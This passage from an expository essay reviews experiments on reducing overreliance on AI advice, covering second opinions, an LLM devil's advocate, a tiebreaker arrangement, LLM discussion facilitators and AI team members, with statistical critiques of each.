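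The second opinions weren't very accurate, either. Judging by how often they matched the AI, those that agreed with it most were right about 72 percent of the time, and those that agreed least about 42 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. Yet the least accurate ones reduced overreliance the most, because they disagreed with the AI most often. People seem to have reacted to the disagreement without working out who was right. In the second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether Lu and colleagues attributed the second opinions to a person or to another AI.

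Participants may not have tried very hard. Each review was at least 280 words long, but the typical participant finished the first experiment in under three minutes, or less than nine seconds per review. That is too fast to read a review in full, so these results describe people who were skimming. Someone who has studied the material carefully, such as a doctor who has examined a scan, might make better use of a colleague's opinion.

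In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. The most encouraging result came from the 31 people who asked at least once and whose advisers usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61 percent for similar people who didn't have the option, and their underreliance didn't rise significantly.

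However, about two thirds of the people who could ask for a second opinion never did. Those who asked may have been more doubtful of the AI to begin with, and matching them with others of similar age and education doesn't rule that out. They also asked almost as often when the AI was right (47 percent of reviews) as when it was wrong (51 percent), so they weren't good at telling when they needed help. Among everyone who had the option, underreliance rose and overreliance didn't fall significantly.

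### A devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a view so that the group has to defend it. People in this role often argue half-heartedly or worry that the others will dislike them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5. The study followed up on the chatroom experiment in which groups had accepted more wrong predictions than individuals.

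The 120 groups, most of them with three members, each judged whether eight defendants would reoffend. Members first made private predictions, then saw the prediction of a program that was right about 56 percent of the time, talked, and voted. Twenty-four groups had no advocate. The rest had one that challenged either the program's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied whenever somebody argued for the side it opposed.

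Only the version that joined the discussion and challenged the program significantly improved accuracy. The gain was at most about seven percentage points, with a p-value of .047. Because the study compared four versions with the same control groups, the chance that at least one would produce a result this strong by luck could be nearly one in five.

None of the four significantly reduced how often groups followed the program when it was wrong, which was the main reason for trying them. Accuracy improved mostly for defendants like those in the program's training data. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes out of that data, which made the program much less accurate for them, and the advocate didn't reliably help with these defendants.

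Challenging the majority can even backfire. If the program is wrong and two of the three members have already noticed, an advocate that challenges the majority will defend the program's mistake, whereas one that challenges the program will support the two members who noticed it.

Neither kind of advocate has any information about whether the advice is wrong. An objection that appears every time is a bit like the word "Verify" that Skitka put beside every instruction. Such an objection can help only if it leads people to reasons they can judge for themselves, and a defendant's profile contains few of these. A newer model would argue better than GPT-3.5, against correct advice as well as wrong advice.

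Members of the groups that did best thought they had done worst, and they rated their teammates' information as less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. This is probably because they had argued the most. Some people got tired of an advocate that kept repeating itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A manager who relied on members' assessments of their own performance would probably have dropped the only version that worked.

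An artificial dissenter may be more useful to someone who already disagrees but is afraid to say so, like a first officer who has noticed a captain's mistake. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a language model that played devil's advocate in groups with unequal power. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the effect on the groups' decisions seemed subtle, and another junior member doubted it was worth the extra effort.

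### Keeping the judgements separate

An organisation can also avoid having people weigh the AI's advice by not showing it to anyone. This extends blinded checking from a colleague's result to the computer's. In the tiebreaker arrangement from *Beyond AI advice*, one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways.

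| First person | AI | Second person | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| **Total** | | | **0.826** |

The arrangement gets about 83 of 100 cases right, slightly more than the AI alone and many more than one person alone. It is a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person works only on the 38 cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

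In the ten sets of real decisions, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice every time, with an average gain of about 4.5 points. The second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

The arrangement is a weak defence against wrong AI answers, though. It stops a wrong answer only if both people independently get the case right, which happens 49 percent of the time in the example. One person who had never seen the AI's answer would be right 70 percent of the time. This is the rule from the engineers' case that requires both people to object, and it has the same drawback.

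The real decisions show the same pattern. The tiebreaker arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. At those rates, it would have no advantage if the AI were right about 53 percent of the time, which is only slightly less often than the programs in the two reoffending experiments were. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so the arrangement is a poor choice where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

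It fails most clearly when people are little better than chance. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. The formula gives about 69 percent, so the human votes make the result far worse than the AI's answers alone. In some versions of this task, people did better when they saw the AI's advice with an explanation.

The comparison is also a little unfair to ordinary advice, because the tiebreaker arrangement used a second person in many cases and the advice arrangement never did. Some of the gain may come from the second person's extra work rather than from keeping the judgements separate. A fairer test would add a second person to the advice arrangement whenever the first disagreed with the advice.

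The researchers calculated the results by combining answers that people had already given, so nobody worked as a tiebreaker. In a workplace, a tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which answer was whose.

An organisation can save its most accurate people for breaking ties. When the least accurate third of people made the first judgement and someone from the most accurate third broke ties, the result was 17 points better than when the least accurate people just received AI advice.

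### Facilitating the discussion

A facilitator manages a discussion without taking sides, for example by summarising it or asking quiet members what they think. Facilitation could help a group whose members have enough information between them to catch an error but haven't combined it. For instance, one operator may know that a technician replaced a sensor that morning, and another may have noticed an odd reading, but neither has a strong reason to doubt the aid's diagnosis until they talk.

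Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the members' combined information points to the best option but each member's own information does not. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision of this kind. For each of three candidates, every member saw four ratings that the others also saw and two that nobody else saw. The right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings across all ten.

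Two thirds of the groups had a facilitator based on GPT-5, which wasn't given the candidates' ratings or the right choice. After each new message, the system scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or challenge an early favourite, and it stepped in only if one of the scores was high enough. In half of these groups everybody saw its messages, and in the other half each member received private ones.

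All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of groups without a facilitator and in 56.5 percent of groups with either kind of facilitator. This is a large improvement, but a group counted as successful only if it was unanimous. Facilitated groups were also more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. The published odds ratios for unanimity fit the last two rows of this table.

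| Out of 46 groups in each condition | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members chose different candidates | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Of the groups that agreed, 65 percent chose the right candidate without a facilitator and 69 percent with one. The facilitator therefore seems to have helped groups reach agreement much more than it improved the choices of those that agreed. The additional agreements were still useful, since about three quarters of them were on the right candidate. But some of the divided groups would have chosen the right candidate if they had gone with the majority, and facilitated groups were slightly more likely than the others to agree on a wrong one.

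A larger experiment found no such improvement. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds to bring in quiet members and keep track of pros and cons. The least active members participated more and the groups shared more information, but neither these groups nor those with a human facilitator made significantly better decisions.

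Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator worked better because it stepped in only when needed and targeted specific problems. Another possible reason is that members in the hiring task did not all lean towards the same wrong candidate, so they had more reason to compare their information than members in the city task, whose own information all favoured the same wrong city. A group whose members have all seen the same wrong AI advice is more like the groups in the city task, so that task's less encouraging result is more relevant here.

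In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real donations between charities. Each member gave a separate allocation before and after a discussion of up to five minutes. The task had no right answer, and the main measure was how much closer the three allocations became. One study compared three language models as facilitators, and the other compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement.

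This doesn't really conflict with the result on hiring. In the first round of the charity task, the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion, which left little room for improvement. Half of the unfacilitated hiring groups, by contrast, ended up divided. The hiring groups could also settle their question by discovering facts, while the charity groups had mostly preferences to discuss. Neither experiment gave people wrong AI advice, so showing that a facilitator can produce agreement doesn't show that it helps a group catch an error.

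Facilitators also changed what the groups decided. With one style of facilitation, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than without a facilitator. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think such shifts happen partly because facilitators repeat unusual proposals and make them seem more legitimate. A facilitator is therefore another automated aid that can mislead the whole group at once, and members may not think to check it because it appears neutral.

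People preferred having a facilitator even though it produced no measurable improvement. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation became no more equal. With the devil's advocate, the groups whose decisions improved had rated their own performance lowest. Asking people whether a method helped them therefore seems to be a poor way of finding out whether it did.

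### An AI as a member of the team

Some researchers have made the AI a member of the team. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 student teams a hidden-profile task about hiring a pilot. Twenty-five teams had three people and no AI. Another 28 had three people and a ChatGPT-based teammate called Alex, which had all the information spread among the three people. The last 28 had two people and a version of Alex that had only the information a third person would have had.

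Teams with the AI, Alex, made better decisions than teams without AI only when Alex had all the information. When Alex had only some of it, people tended to distrust Alex, even though the facts that only it had were correct and the team needed them. This was probably in part because nobody else could confirm those facts.

Language models sometimes make things up, so it is reasonable to distrust a claim that nobody can confirm. But this means teams may benefit least from an AI when it provides new information. The partly informed Alex's recommendation was also unreliable, because its share of the facts, like each person's, favoured the wrong candidate. The best response was to use Alex's facts and ignore its recommendation, which is harder than trusting or distrusting it entirely.

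The experiment can't show whether teams would have noticed false information, because Alex was supposed to supply only correct facts. Researchers could test this by having Alex supply a few false facts that contradict something one member knows, then recording whether that member speaks up and whether the others listen.

An AI member can also have a vote. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, put pairs of English teachers on a committee with an AI to rank three student essays. All three members scored the essays separately, then discussed them and voted. There were only ten committees, and the researchers studied how the teachers treated the AI, not how accurate the rankings were. Teachers valued its opinion but gave it a secondary role because it couldn't follow the discussion or build on what they said. Current models are much better at both, so teachers might now give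 an AI more influence.

On a committee like this, the AI's vote decides the winner when the two teachers disagree about which of two essays should win, even if neither teacher listens to the AI. The program seems to have settled arguments between pairs in the chatroom in much the same way.
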